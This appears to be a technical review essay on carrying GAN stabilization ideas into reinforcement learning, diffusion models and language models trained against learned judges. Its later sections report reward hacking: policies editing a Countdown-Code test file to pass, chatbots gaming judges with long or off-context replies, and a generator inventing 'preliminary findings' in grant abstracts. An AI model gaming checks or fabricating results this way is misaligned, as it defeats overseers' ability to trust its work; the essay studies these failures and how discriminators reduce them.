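A small example shows why batch normalization can help. Let the critic's estimate be $w\phi$, where the feature $\phi$ is 10 in one state and 11 in the next, and the reward is 0. With $\gamma=0.99$, the target is $10.89w$ and the estimate is $10w$, so every update moves $w$ further from the correct value, 0. Batch normalization subtracts the average of 10.5, which makes the features −0.5 and 0.5. The target is then $0.495w$ and the estimate is $-0.5w$, so each update shrinks $w$. In this example, batch normalization corrects a bootstrapping problem that GANs do not have.

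*CrossQ* (Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues, 2024) added a similar scheme to SAC with a few lines of code and matched or beat the most sample-efficient methods of the time with much less computation. *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) found the method brittle on another set of control tasks and stabilized it by also controlling the size of the weights.

Batch normalization had repeatedly failed in Atari agents, even though their critics don't take actions as input and so cannot have the mismatch Bhatt and colleagues described. In *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to outdated running averages. When a network is not being updated, it often normalizes with averages from earlier batches, which become less accurate as the agent learns.

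On 26 games, C51 with batch normalization had 48% of plain C51's average score over training when its target network used running averages, and 154% when it used averages from the current batch. Running averages that updated faster gave results in between. Switching to current-batch averages also made batch normalization work in PQN, which has neither replay nor target networks. PQN's final score was then 4.59 times human level, compared with 4.14 with layer normalization, but the two tied under a different loss. These results are better evidence that batch normalization works than that it is the best choice.

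### Step size, plasticity and extrapolation

Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2025) investigated why batch normalization helps critics in *XQC*. They compared 12 critic designs on a difficult task with a simulated dog and measured the condition number of the loss, which is the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest. A high ratio forces gradient descent to take steps that are too small for most directions. Batch normalization gave much lower ratios than layer normalization, and designs with lower ratios generally earned higher returns.

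That correlation comes from a single task, but a test across 55 tasks is consistent with it. The paper's algorithm, XQC, combines batch normalization, weight normalization and a cross-entropy loss. Replacing batch normalization with layer normalization hurt performance more than removing either of the other two.

Weight normalization keeps the length of the weights fixed. With batch normalization, only the direction of the weights matters, and a step of a given size turns a long weight vector less than a short one. As the weights grow, learning therefore slows even at a constant learning rate, and the network can lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data. In XQC, the effective learning rate stayed almost constant with weight normalization but fell towards zero without it.

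This differs from spectral normalization, which limits the layer's slope. A layer of 100 units, each with a weight vector of length 1, can still enlarge the difference between two inputs tenfold if all the vectors point the same way.

Layer normalization may help by limiting extrapolation. It fixes the overall size of the features, so an unfamiliar action cannot produce an arbitrarily large value unless the output weights are large. This might explain why DDPG with layer normalization also trained stably without target networks in the CrossNorm experiments, though it performed worse on average than with them. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the related RMSNorm for the same purpose, alongside batch and weight normalization. Its robot controller outperformed strong alternatives across more than 60 tasks, but the method changes too many things at once to attribute the improvement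 to any one of them.

These successes come mostly from methods that reuse old data. For methods that learn only from the current policy's data, *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) describes the results of normalization as mixed.

### What did not cross over

Pfau and Vinyals suggested label smoothing for tasks with rewards of 0 and 1, but it would do little for a critic trained on squared error. In a one-step task, replacing the rewards with 0.1 and 0.9 changes a correct value $q$ to $0.1+0.8q$, which keeps the ranking of actions and makes the actor's gradient 20% smaller. Label smoothing makes more sense for classifiers, and Blondé and Kalousis used it in their imitation discriminator.

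Pfau and Vinyals also thought that an equivalent of minibatch discrimination could encourage exploration. FlashSAC instead explores by using an entropy bonus and repeating the same random noise over several steps. Historical averaging has not become standard in critics either; CrossQ, XQC and FlashSAC don't use it. Compatible critics, a technique from reinforcement learning, have no obvious use in GANs because the true policy gradient in the image-drawing process is zero.

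| Technique | Evidence in GANs | Evidence in reinforcement learning | Likely mechanism in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | Stabilizes discriminators | Rescues large actor-critic networks; improves Atari agents when limited to some layers; best overall in imitation discriminators | Better optimizer steps; perhaps smaller gradients through the critic |
| Gradient penalty | Convergence proofs near the solution; stable image training | Helps on harder imitation tasks; no gain for value learners | Less overfitting and a smoother reward |
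| Batch normalization | Helped early deep GANs; conflicts with per-image gradient penalties | Large gains when the critic uses suitable averages; failures otherwise | Stable bootstrapping and a better-conditioned loss |
| Layer normalization | Compatible with per-image gradient penalties | Lets DDPG train without target networks; gains vary by task | Possibly bounded extrapolation |
| Weight normalization | Less successful than spectral normalization | Stabilizes CrossQ and improves XQC | Steady effective step size and retained plasticity |
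| Label smoothing | Keeps the discriminator from becoming overconfident | Used in an imitation discriminator; little reason to use it with squared error | Less confident discriminator |
| Minibatch discrimination | Increases variety in some GANs | Not a standard tool for exploration | Unknown |
| Historical averaging | Reduces oscillation | Not a standard part of critics | Unknown |

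## What does the move from GANs to diffusion models show?

While reinforcement learning researchers were adopting techniques for stabilizing GANs, most image researchers were moving away from GANs. In early 2021, GANs still had the best scores on most image benchmarks. BigGAN, introduced in 2018, was strongest on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the StyleGAN family did best on narrower subjects such as bedrooms and cats. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) got better scores than both with diffusion models, which have no discriminator.

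### A loss with no opponent

A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time until an image remains. Each training example combines a real image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ at a randomly chosen noise level $t$:

$$x_t=a_t\,x_0+b_t\,\epsilon$$

The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture and predicts the noise in it. Its loss is the squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\|^2\right]$$

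Dhariwal and Nichol describe this as a stationary training objective. The correct answer depends only on the image and the noise, so it does not change during training. A GAN generator's target changes because the discriminator that defines it is also learning. Training with a single loss also cannot rotate as it does in the $xy$ game.

A diffusion model's loss discourages it from leaving out kinds of images. If 10% of the training images show dogs, 10% of the denoising examples do too, so a model that cannot remove noise from dogs keeps making errors on them. A GAN's generator never receives a real image, so it can stop producing dogs without any term in its loss measuring the omission.

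A fixed target also makes scaling more predictable. A larger network can fit the same target more closely, and there is no second network to keep in balance with it. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) note in *Scalable GANs with Transformers* that DiT, a transformer-based diffusion model, uses the same training settings at every size. When they enlarged a GAN without changing its settings, training often diverged.

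The disadvantage of diffusion models is that they generate images slowly, because of the squared error. Suppose an image is a single pixel that is equally likely to be −1 (black) or 1 (white), and that $a_t=b_t\approx0.71$. The best guess of the clean pixel is then $\tanh(1.41\,x_t)$, which is 0.89 when the noisy pixel is 1. But when the input is pure noise, the best guess is 0, a gray that never occurs in the data. A model that produced the image in one step would therefore output an average. Removing the noise gradually avoids this, because the pixel drifts towards black or white and later guesses become more certain. The ImageNet models of 2021 used 250 steps per image, while a GAN needs one.

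### The 2021 results

Dhariwal and Nichol compared the two kinds of model at a resolution of 256 × 256. Lower FID and higher recall are better.

| Images | GAN | GAN: FID, recall | Diffusion: FID, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | StyleGAN | 2.35, 0.48 | 1.90, 0.51 |
| Horses | StyleGAN2 | 3.84, 0.48 | 2.57, 0.55 |
| Cats | StyleGAN2 | 7.25, 0.43 | 5.57, 0.52 |
| ImageNet, no guidance | BigGAN-deep | 6.95, 0.28 | 10.94, 0.63 |
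| ImageNet, with guidance | BigGAN-deep | 6.95, 0.28 | 4.59, 0.52 |

On ImageNet at this resolution, diffusion outperformed GANs only with classifier guidance, which trains a separate classifier on noisy images and, at each sampling step, moves the image along the classifier's gradient towards the desired class. Classifier guidance therefore uses a pathwise gradient through a frozen evaluator, but only during sampling and without changing the diffusion model's parameters.

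Although moderate guidance from the classifier improved the images, strong guidance had the familiar side effect of narrowing their range. Making the guidance ten times as strong raised precision, the share of samples that look like real data, from 0.82 to 0.88. But recall, which measures how much of the real data's variety the samples cover, fell from 0.52 to 0.32, and FID worsened from 4.59 to 9.11.

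### Why did diffusion win?

Instability is the most common explanation, and recent attempts to build larger GANs support it. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Flow Models* that GAN training diverged with a standard transformer. They attribute this to an ambiguity in the adversarial loss, which requires the generator's samples to match the data but does not determine which noise vector should produce which sample. If the noise and the data follow the same bell curve centered at zero, $G(z)=z$ and $G(z)=-z$ are equally good. They argue that the generator keeps drifting among such solutions.

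Their remedy adds a penalty on the distance between each noise vector and its image, $\|G(z)-z\|^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. The penalty favors one particular mapping and weakens over training so that it doesn't distort the final images. With it, a standard transformer trained from scratch and reached an FID of 2.38 on ImageNet, generating each image in a single step.

Hyun and colleagues stabilized transformer GANs without this penalty, so drift need not prevent stable training. They traced the divergence at larger sizes to the learning rate. In a wider network, the same learning rate changes the output more at each step, so they reduced the rate in proportion to the width. Their medium-sized model diverged at the small model's learning rate but trained stably at the reduced one. With this rule, FID fell roughly as $C^{-0.456}$, where $C$ is the training compute, so doubling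 the compute lowered FID by about 27% over the range they tested. GANs can therefore scale predictably too, but they need corrections that diffusion models did not need.

Poor coverage is a second possible reason. BigGAN-deep's recall of 0.28 was far below that of either diffusion model. Dhariwal and Nichol also found that the diffusion samples included subjects missing from BigGAN's, such as single flamingos and a tench (a kind of fish) that no one was holding. A few months earlier, *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) had compared BigGAN-deep with a small diffusion model on smaller images. The GAN had better FID but worse recall.

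But this weakness was less severe in some GANs than in others. StyleGAN's recall on bedrooms was only 0.03 below the diffusion model's. The largest GAN trained by Hyun and colleagues reached a recall of 0.57 on ImageNet, compared with 0.53 for MeanFlow, a one-step model from the diffusion family. Although better coverage made diffusion attractive, in 2021 the diffusion model with the best coverage had a worse FID than BigGAN until guidance reduced that coverage.

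GANs may also have suffered from old network designs. Dhariwal and Nichol originally suspected the opposite, that GANs were ahead partly because researchers had refined their architectures for longer. They tested changes to the diffusion network on smaller ImageNet images, and the best combination lowered FID from 13.2 to 10.2. Diffusion models later moved to transformers, while most large GANs kept convolutional networks. R3GAN's gains from modern networks fit the explanation that GANs' designs were outdated, as do the following ImageNet results, which Hyun and colleagues collected.

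| Model | Type | Parameters | Network passes per image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | GAN | 112 million | 1 | 6.95 |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 569 million | 1 | 3.45 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 166 million | 1 | 2.30 |
| GAT-XL/2 (Hyun and colleagues) | Transformer GAN | 602 million | 1 | 2.18 |
| MeanFlow-XL/2 | One-step flow model | 676 million | 1 | 3.43 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 675 million | 500 | 2.27 |
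| LightningDiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 675 million | 500 | 1.35 |

These results are evidence against the idea that GANs are inherently much worse. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023), which used human judgments as well as automated measures, also found StyleGAN-XL comparable to DiT with about a quarter of the parameters. However, StyleGAN-XL's ImageNet-trained discriminator may make its FID look too good, and the best multi-step diffusion model is still well ahead. A modern architecture is also not enough to make GAN training stable, since Lin and colleagues' GAN, built on a standard transformer, diverged without their added penalty.

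The remaining possibility is that diffusion models improved faster because more people worked on them. Hyun and colleagues got a substantial gain by training the discriminator's internal features to resemble those of a pretrained vision model, a technique borrowed from diffusion research. They also worked in the compressed image space that diffusion models commonly use. GANs may have missed years of such improvements.

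Differences in research effort cannot easily explain why diffusion models first overtook GANs, though. GANs had been the focus of image generation research for years, and diffusion models took the lead within about a year of first producing high-quality images. Effort better explains the later gap, but it partly depends on stability, because researchers tend to leave methods that need retuning whenever the network changes. No experiment separates the effects of effort and instability. The most plausible account is that GANs could have improved further than they did, but that each improvement required more tuning.

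### Adversarial losses return at the end of training

The move to diffusion did not remove discriminators entirely. Many diffusion models generate a compressed representation, or latent, which a separate decoder turns into an image. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that training this decoder usually involves an adversarial loss, because training on reconstruction alone makes images blurry.

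Researchers then returned to using discriminators to train the generators themselves, mainly to reduce the number of sampling steps. Distillation trains a fast student model to reproduce a slow teacher's output, but a one-step student trained with squared error tends to produce averages. Feng, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *One-Forcing*, credit adversarial diffusion distillation (2024) with sharpening one-step images and adversarial post-training (2025) with extending the approach to one-step video.

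Their own method generates video one frame at a time and combines an adversarial loss with a form of distillation that matches the teacher's distribution instead of its individual outputs. An earlier model that used this distillation without a discriminator produced blurry frames when it generated them in one step. The new method scored 83.76 on the VBench video benchmark, the best result among the one-step methods of its kind that they compared. This score does not isolate the discriminator's contribution, because they also switched from generating several frames together to generating one at a time.

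#### Stable Audio 3

Evans, Parker and colleagues (2026) applied a similar sequence to music and sound effects in *Stable Audio 3*. They first trained a model by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that also predicts a fixed target by regression. A short distillation stage then taught the model to go directly from any noise level to the teacher's final output. That stage's squared-error loss removed fine detail, so the last stage dropped the teacher and used a discriminator that compared the model's output with real recordings.

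The table gives results for the largest model on clips of up to two minutes. FAD is an audio counterpart of FID, and lower scores are better.

| Version | Sampling steps | Music FAD | Sound effects FAD | Generation time for two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After flow matching | 50 | 0.116 | 0.282 | 3.90 s |
| After all three stages | 8 | 0.101 | 0.259 | 0.81 s |
| After all three stages | 1 | 0.273 | 0.604 | 0.28 s |

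The final model was faster and slightly better at eight steps, but much worse at one. The comparison also combines the effects of the distillation, the discriminator and a further loss that rewards agreement between the audio and the prompt. Evans and colleagues credit this loss with preventing mode collapse. Their listening test included only the finished versions of Stable Audio 3, so it does not show whether people hear an improvement from the later stages.

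#### Pixel diffusion

Lin and colleagues isolate the effect of the adversarial loss better in their pixel experiments. They started with fully trained diffusion models that produce pixels directly and kept the number of sampling steps unchanged. They trained one copy of each model further with its original loss, and another copy for the same amount with an adversarial loss added.

The adversarial loss raised recall for both pixel models, from 0.361 to 0.406 for DeCo and from 0.319 to 0.403 for PixelGen. It also lowered DeCo's FID from 33.27 to 28.59. An adversarial loss can therefore increase variety when it refines a model that already covers the data.

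The original DeCo images had too little fine detail. The adversarial loss raised the share of measured power in high frequencies, which correspond to fine texture, from 2.1% to 3.9%. It also brought the overall balance of coarse and fine detail close to that of real photographs. Sharpening the original images with an ordinary filter until they had a similar balance lowered FID only to 32.3, so the discriminator did more than sharpen edges. The adversarial loss did not bring the generated images closer to the training images, which is evidence against memorization.

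Lin and colleagues kept the discriminator's role narrow. They used the original diffusion loss throughout and gave the adversarial loss a weight of only 0.1. They also left out the adversarial loss at high noise levels, where an image's layout is still unsettled and the discriminator might add detail to the wrong shapes. Discriminators built on frozen, pretrained vision networks tended to work better than those trained from scratch, which barely improved FID.

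The same approach failed on two models that generate latents, SANA and PixArt-α. The table compares each with its control.

| Model | Discriminator's input | FID, without → with | Recall, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCo | Pixels | 33.27 → 28.59 | 0.361 → 0.406 |
| SANA | Latents | 36.58 → 36.24 | 0.340 → 0.325 |
| SANA | Decoded images | 36.58 → 40.95 | 0.340 → 0.219 |
| PixArt-α | Latents | 33.70 → 35.08 | 0.433 → 0.425 |
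| PixArt-α | Decoded images | 33.70 → 34.25 | 0.433 → 0.188 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the failure largely to the frozen decoder. When they made small changes to PixArt's latents, fine detail in the decoded images changed 3.5 to 11 times less than when they made the same changes directly to pixels. The generator could therefore do little to fix the flaw that the discriminator corrected in DeCo. But the models also differ in other ways, and adversarial training doesn't always fail on latents, which Stable Audio 3 and ROAD's text-to-image generator both produce. A good starting model is not enough, and two of these runs lost much of their variety.

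*Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) reports further gains from adversarial post-training, both on ImageNet and in text-to-image generation. It also started from flow-matching models that were already trained.

### How much does the starting point matter?

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, tested this most directly, though without a discriminator. Their network first learns to reconstruct real images from mixtures of 80% noise and 20% image. It then becomes a one-step generator, and a second stage trains it to match real images by comparing whole groups of generated and real images. This stage uses optimal transport, which finds the pairing of generated and real images with the smallest total distance, measured in the features of frozen vision networks.

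The best version reached an FID of 1.19 on ImageNet with about 239 × 10¹⁸ computing operations. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) matched distributions from scratch and reported an FID of 1.29. Park and colleagues measured an FID of 1.33 for that model and put its training compute at 3,744 × 10¹⁸ operations, almost 16 times as much. Matching distributions from scratch is therefore possible, but a simple reconstruction task seems to greatly reduce the computation needed.

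In shorter runs, a model whose first stage used 80% noise reached an FID of 1.65, while one whose first stage used pure noise reached only 65.08. Pure noise contains no information about the image, so the best reconstruction is an average image for each class. Training on it teaches the network to ignore its input, which may be an unusually bad starting point. The gap may overstate the advantage of the 80% noise model over a network with random initial parameters.

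"Close to the data" also needs a careful definition, because after the first stage the model's one-step images were still noisy and poor, yet it produced clean ones within 1,250 updates of the second. Park and colleagues suggest that reconstruction prepares the parameters so that small changes to them move the images in useful directions. Among four models, those whose outputs responded more strongly in the directions favored by the second loss ended with a better FID, but four models are too few to establish the explanation.

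This is strong evidence about distribution matching but only indirect evidence about adversarial training, because frozen features cannot adapt to the generator as a discriminator does. D2O (2025) offers more direct evidence about adversarial training. Park and colleagues cite it for turning a pretrained diffusion model into a one-step generator through adversarial fine-tuning alone.

These results fit the view that training against a discriminator works better for sharpening a model already close to the data distribution than for learning that distribution from scratch. Some GANs trained from scratch now match strong diffusion models on FID, but their training is fragile and takes a lot of tuning. One likely reason is that a discriminator's gradients do little to restore kinds of image missing from the generator's output. A pretrained model already produces most kinds, so the discriminator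 only has to correct their details.

### Does the same reasoning apply to learned judges?

Language models are trained in a similar sequence. They first learn to predict the next token in a fixed body of text, which is also a task with no opponent, and only later train against a judge. Researchers in both fields try to preserve what the model learned in the first stage. Lin and colleagues kept the diffusion loss active, and language-model training often penalizes movement away from the original model.

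However, an image discriminator and a judge usually serve different goals. The discriminator pushes the generator towards the pretraining data, and an ideal one stops pushing when the generator's distribution matches the data's. A judge typically rewards answers that are better than the average pretraining text, so a model that pretraining has brought close to that text may still be far from the answers that score highest. If the judge is frozen, its scores can keep pushing the model after the answers have stopped improving.

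The first stage also leaves different flaws in image and language models. Squared error can make an image model average several possible images into a blur. A language model assigns a separate probability to each possible next token, so it can give two words equal chances without blending them. Removing blur with a discriminator was one of the main reasons adversarial losses returned to image generation, and that reason doesn't apply to language models.

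Pretraining may matter even more for language models, because their score-function updates depend on the answers they sample. If a model almost never samples a good answer, the judge's scores can do little to improve it.

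## What happens when language models train against judges that learn with them?

Researchers trained text generators against discriminators well before judges became a standard way to train language models. Because words are discrete, SeqGAN (2017) used a policy gradient and treated the discriminator's score as a reward. Text GANs had a poor early record and never replaced next-token training. ACTUAL, also from 2017, reduced test loss only slightly, even with pre-training. TextGAIL (2021) applied the idea to a small pretrained language model, but Bou and colleagues point out that its tests covered the quality and variety of text, not exact answers. TextGAIL also trained the generator directly on expert texts, which for a reasoning model would require experts' written reasoning.

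Today the generator and the judge can both start as capable language models. The generator already writes some good answers for the judge to reward, and the judge has learned a lot about the subject.

### A judge's probability as the only reward

Bou and colleagues call their method Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). For each question $x$, the generator writes its reasoning and a final answer $y$. The judge receives the question and the answer, but never the reasoning, and outputs a single token that classifies the answer as a reference or as generated. Its probability for "reference", $D(x,y)$, is the generator's reward:

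$$r(x,y)=\mathbf{1}[\text{the output has the right format}]\;D(x,y)$$

The generator trains with GRPO and a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The judge trains with a cross-entropy loss to distinguish the reference answers from the generator's latest ones. Badly formatted outputs receive no reward and are left out of the judge's training data, because stray reasoning in them would reveal which answers were generated.

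To keep the judge from getting too far ahead, an update gate tracks a running average of its accuracy. After a warm-up period, the algorithm skips the judge's update whenever this average exceeds a threshold (90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks). It can skip at most 20 or 50 updates in a row, depending on the task. The gate is a version of the freezing trick on Pfau and Vinyals's 2016 list.

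The hardest experiment, on grant abstracts, added two more stabilizers. A third of each judge batch came from replay, which pairs answers from the generator's last 500 batches with their references. A slowly updated copy of the judge supplied the rewards, moving 0.5% of the way towards the newest judge at each update. This kind of lag can destabilize a GAN, although training stays stable if the policy changes slowly enough. Bou and colleagues did not test the grant task without replay or the slowly updated copy, so how much either helped is unknown.

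### Can a judge replace exact rewards?

Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on three tasks with checkable answers, without using the checker to compute its rewards. The first task was four-digit multiplication. The second was Countdown-Code, in which the model edited a Python file to combine given numbers into a target value and could cheat by editing the test file. In the third, the model converted SMILES strings, which represent molecules as text, into chemical formulas.

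The table gives scores on held-out problems. "Imitation" is ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, and the model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Task | Generator | Imitation | Exact reward | RAL, judge of the same size | RAL, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.938 | 0.861 | 0.949 (4) |
| Countdown-Code | 1.7 | 0.449 | 0.858 | 0.718 | 0.878 (32) |
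| Chemical formulas | 8 | 0.945 | 0.679 | 0.773 | 0.816 (32) |

On the first two tasks, the larger judges matched the exact reward. Their small leads are within the margin of error, and RAL also trained for longer than the exact-reward runs. A judge no larger than the generator did clearly worse than the exact reward on both tasks. On Countdown-Code, the successful judge was 19 times the generator's size, which increases the compute needed for training but not for using the finished model.

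RAL clearly beat the exact reward on chemical formulas. This may be because a right-or-wrong reward gives no training signal when all eight answers in a GRPO group are wrong, while a judge can still score a formula with one misplaced hydrogen above a wild guess. But plain imitation beat both. The imitation models answered without writing out reasoning, which ruined their multiplication but evidently did little harm on formulas. Training an adversarial judge is therefore not always worthwhile when a task has reference answers.

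The claim that the judge learned from reference answers alone also needs qualification. The multiplication judge's prompt described the references as exact products, and the Countdown-Code judge's prompt listed the rules for a valid solution. The Countdown-Code references came from GPT-5.5, and a program had discarded the incorrect ones, so a verifier shaped the data even though it gave no rewards. The chemistry judge's prompt contained no such description of a correct answer, so the chemistry result is better evidence that a judge can infer the standard from examples.

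### Grant abstracts that pass as real

No program can check a grant abstract. Bou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter generator to write abstracts from the titles of grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health, against a judge with 235 billion parameters. Evaluators then saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and tried to pick out the generated one. All the human evaluators held or were pursuing a PhD in a biomedical field.

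| Generator | Share of comparisons that fooled humans | Share that fooled five language models |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

Human experts therefore did no better than guessing against RAL. However, the generator had already fooled them 44% of the time before training, and the margin of error on the final figure is 9 points. The change was much clearer with the language-model evaluators, which the untrained generator had fooled at most 4% of the time. GPT, Claude and Gemini worked from a prompt, without training on real abstracts, but a model trained by imitation on real abstracts also fooled the language models only 4% of the time.

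These rates measure resemblance to real abstracts. The generator was given only a title, and it learned to support its hypotheses with invented "preliminary findings." One abstract that fooled all five language models described successful treatment of mice with kidney injuries. Real grant abstracts often cite such results, so a judge that reads only the title and the abstract cannot detect the fabrication, and more training on the same references would not change that.

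Training also oscillated. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on replayed abstracts stayed high. This suggests the generator kept finding new ways to fool the judge rather than reusing old ones.

### What happened with frozen judges

In another experiment, Bou and colleagues asked a generator for a plausible research abstract without naming a subject. All 5,000 references were medical or biomedical. With a co-trained judge, almost all the abstracts became biomedical, and their variety fell, then recovered. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as a frozen judge, the reward rose steadily, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters.

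This comparison does not isolate the effect of updating the judge, because the two judges differed in other ways:

| | Frozen judge | Co-trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-14B |
| Input | A real and a generated abstract | One abstract |
| Information about the subject | The prompt named it | Learned from references |
| Reward | 0 or 1 | A probability |

A cleaner test would freeze the co-trained judge partway through and continue training the generator. The frozen Haiku judge had two apparent advantages, a real abstract for comparison and a prompt that named the subject. The same model also classified the finished abstracts by subject, using a different prompt that explicitly excluded environmental toxicology, and did not count the oyster studies as biomedical. Haiku could therefore detect the problem when a prompt spelled it out, but it did not penalize the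 problem when choosing between pairs of abstracts.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble in *Echo-N1*, where they trained a companion chatbot to sound human and show empathy. They first prompted leading general-purpose models to judge whether a reply came from a person. The reward kept rising while the chatbot's replies grew strange. These judges were right only 42% to 51% of the time on an ordinary test set.

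The researchers then trained their own judges before the chatbot's reinforcement learning. One judged each reply without seeing the conversation and was 91% accurate, both on ordinary replies and on a collection of replies that had fooled the prompted models. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot still exploited this judge with natural-sounding replies that did not fit the conversation. A second judge, which also read the conversation, was only 31% accurate on the difficult collection, but only this judge worked for training. Testing on replies that had fooled one judge therefore poorly predicted how the next would fail.

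The empathy judges showed a similar mismatch. A reward model that output a single number agreed with 98% of held-out preferences, but the chatbot learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer replies. A judge that reasoned in words agreed with only 93% but gave steadier training. That run also used the judge of human-like style, which may have helped. When the single-number model compared each reply with a fixed reference reply, the exploitation began after about 4,000 samples instead of 3,000. Zhang and colleagues also found that rewards of 0 or 1 delayed it. The frozen Haiku judge used both precautions and its generator still collapsed, so they may delay exploitation without preventing it.

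### One model as both policy and judge

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, also trained a reasoning model from reference answers alone. In their method, RARO, one language model is both the policy and the judge. The policy answers questions, and the judge compares each answer with an expert's and either tries to identify the expert's or declares a tie. As in the relativistic GAN loss, every comparison includes a real example.

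Near the end of training, once the two answers are equally good, a judge that must choose can only guess, which makes the policy's reward random. The tie option addresses this problem. Suppose the judge receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie. It then does best to choose only when it is more than 55% confident. If it declares a tie, the policy receives a fixed reward.

RARO reached 54.4% accuracy on a number puzzle, close to the 57.7% from training with exact rewards and well above the 40.7% from imitation. The gap to exact rewards was wider on DeepMath, a set of general mathematics problems, where a 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.5% with RARO and 66.2% with exact rewards. For poetry, which has no exact reward, GPT-5 chose the 7-billion-parameter model's poems over the experts' poems 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% after imitation.

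Cai and colleagues also removed one component at a time from a smaller model, which scored 41.3% on DeepMath with all of them.

| Component removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Replay of past answers | 35.4% |
| The judge's written reasoning | 35.9% |
| Comparison with an expert's answer | 36.9% |
| Tie option | 38.6% |
| Sharing one model between the roles | 39.4% |

Each score has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the drop from using separate models is uncertain, but the drop from removing replay is hard to dismiss as noise. Without replay, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks as the judge lost its ability to detect old ones. Even with replay, the policy's and judge's rewards oscillated on poetry but were stable on the mathematical tasks.

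RAL matched exact rewards on two tasks and RARO did not, perhaps because RAL could use a judge much larger than its generator. RAL also fell short on those tasks when its judge was the same size as its generator. But the two methods differ in their tasks, rewards and judge formats, so judge size may not fully explain the difference.

### A discriminator with a verifier

Damani and colleagues addressed a different problem, in which a verifier exists but misses part of what people want. They multiply the verifier's result by the discriminator's probability, so the expected reward is the share of answers that pass the verifier times the average probability the discriminator gives those answers.

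In bug fixing, their method raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as human programmers' edits. Training on the verifier alone reached similar accuracy, but by rewriting whole functions. In story writing, where the verifier was a language model, their method raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the verifier alone produced a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

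Another experiment used Countdown-Code with a verifier that runs the policy's own test file, which the policy may have altered. Training on this verifier alone led to cheating in more than 96% of answers, even with a KL penalty. With the discriminator, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

Adding the two signals worked much less well here than multiplying them. Suppose a cheating answer passes the verifier, scoring 1, but gets only 0.02 from the discriminator, while an honest attempt fails the verifier, scoring 0, but gets 0.5 from the discriminator. Adding the scores gives the cheating answer a reward of 1.02 and the honest attempt 0.5, which favors cheating. Multiplying them gives 0.02 and 0, so the cheating answer gets almost no reward.

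The policy cheated less often than the theory predicts. About 10% of the demonstrations also contained cheating, and an ideal discriminator would give a high score to any kind of cheating that was rarer in the policy's answers than in the demonstrations. It would therefore tolerate cheating at up to roughly the same rate. The policy may have cheated in a different way from the demonstrations, which would make its cheating easy to detect, but the experiment does not show whether it did.

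The discriminator's input strongly affected training stability. When it read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely. Giving it short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier and raised the verifier's reward, but it could no longer detect flaws the descriptions left out.

### Distillation and adversarial process reward models

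Generative adversarial distillation (GAD, 2025) replaces the human references with answers from a stronger language model, the teacher. The student is the generator, and a discriminator trained alongside it learns to tell its answers from the teacher's. A student that matched the teacher perfectly would also copy its mistakes. Damani and colleagues note that GAD needs only the teacher's text, not its token probabilities, so the teacher can be a proprietary model.

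*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* reverses the purpose of the game by training a generator in order to improve the judge. The judge is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The generator starts from a correct step and tries to introduce an error that the judge will miss. An automatic check against the reference solution then labels the altered step as correct or incorrect. The generator gains 1 point if the judge misses the error, gets 0 if the judge catches it, and loses 1 if the altered step is still correct. Half of the solution steps used to train the judge are correct, and the rest come from current and past generators.

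The paper uses optimistic gradients and argues that KL and entropy terms guarantee convergence by making each player's objective concave in its own strategy. That condition is not sufficient in a general-sum game, where the penalties must also be strong enough to outweigh the interaction between the players. For example, if one player minimizes $\tfrac12x^2-2xy$ and the other minimizes $\tfrac12y^2-2xy$, each has a well-defined best response, but $x$ and $y$ grow in magnitude without limit from any start with $x=y\neq0$.

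Once trained, the judge helps another model choose among candidate steps. The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest earlier process reward model, but several averages in its main results do not match the individual scores. Plain averages of those scores over five mathematics benchmarks give smaller but consistent leads of 1.8 to 2.9 points for the four models tested.

| Method | Supervision | Main outcome |
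|---|---|---|
| RAL | Reference answers | Matched exact rewards on two tasks and beat them on a third, with large judges |
| RARO | Reference answers | Beat imitation but stayed below exact rewards |
| Discriminator times verifier | Reference answers and a verifier | Kept the verifier's accuracy gains with more human-like answers |
| Adversarial process reward model | Step-by-step solutions and an automatic check | A better judge for choosing steps |

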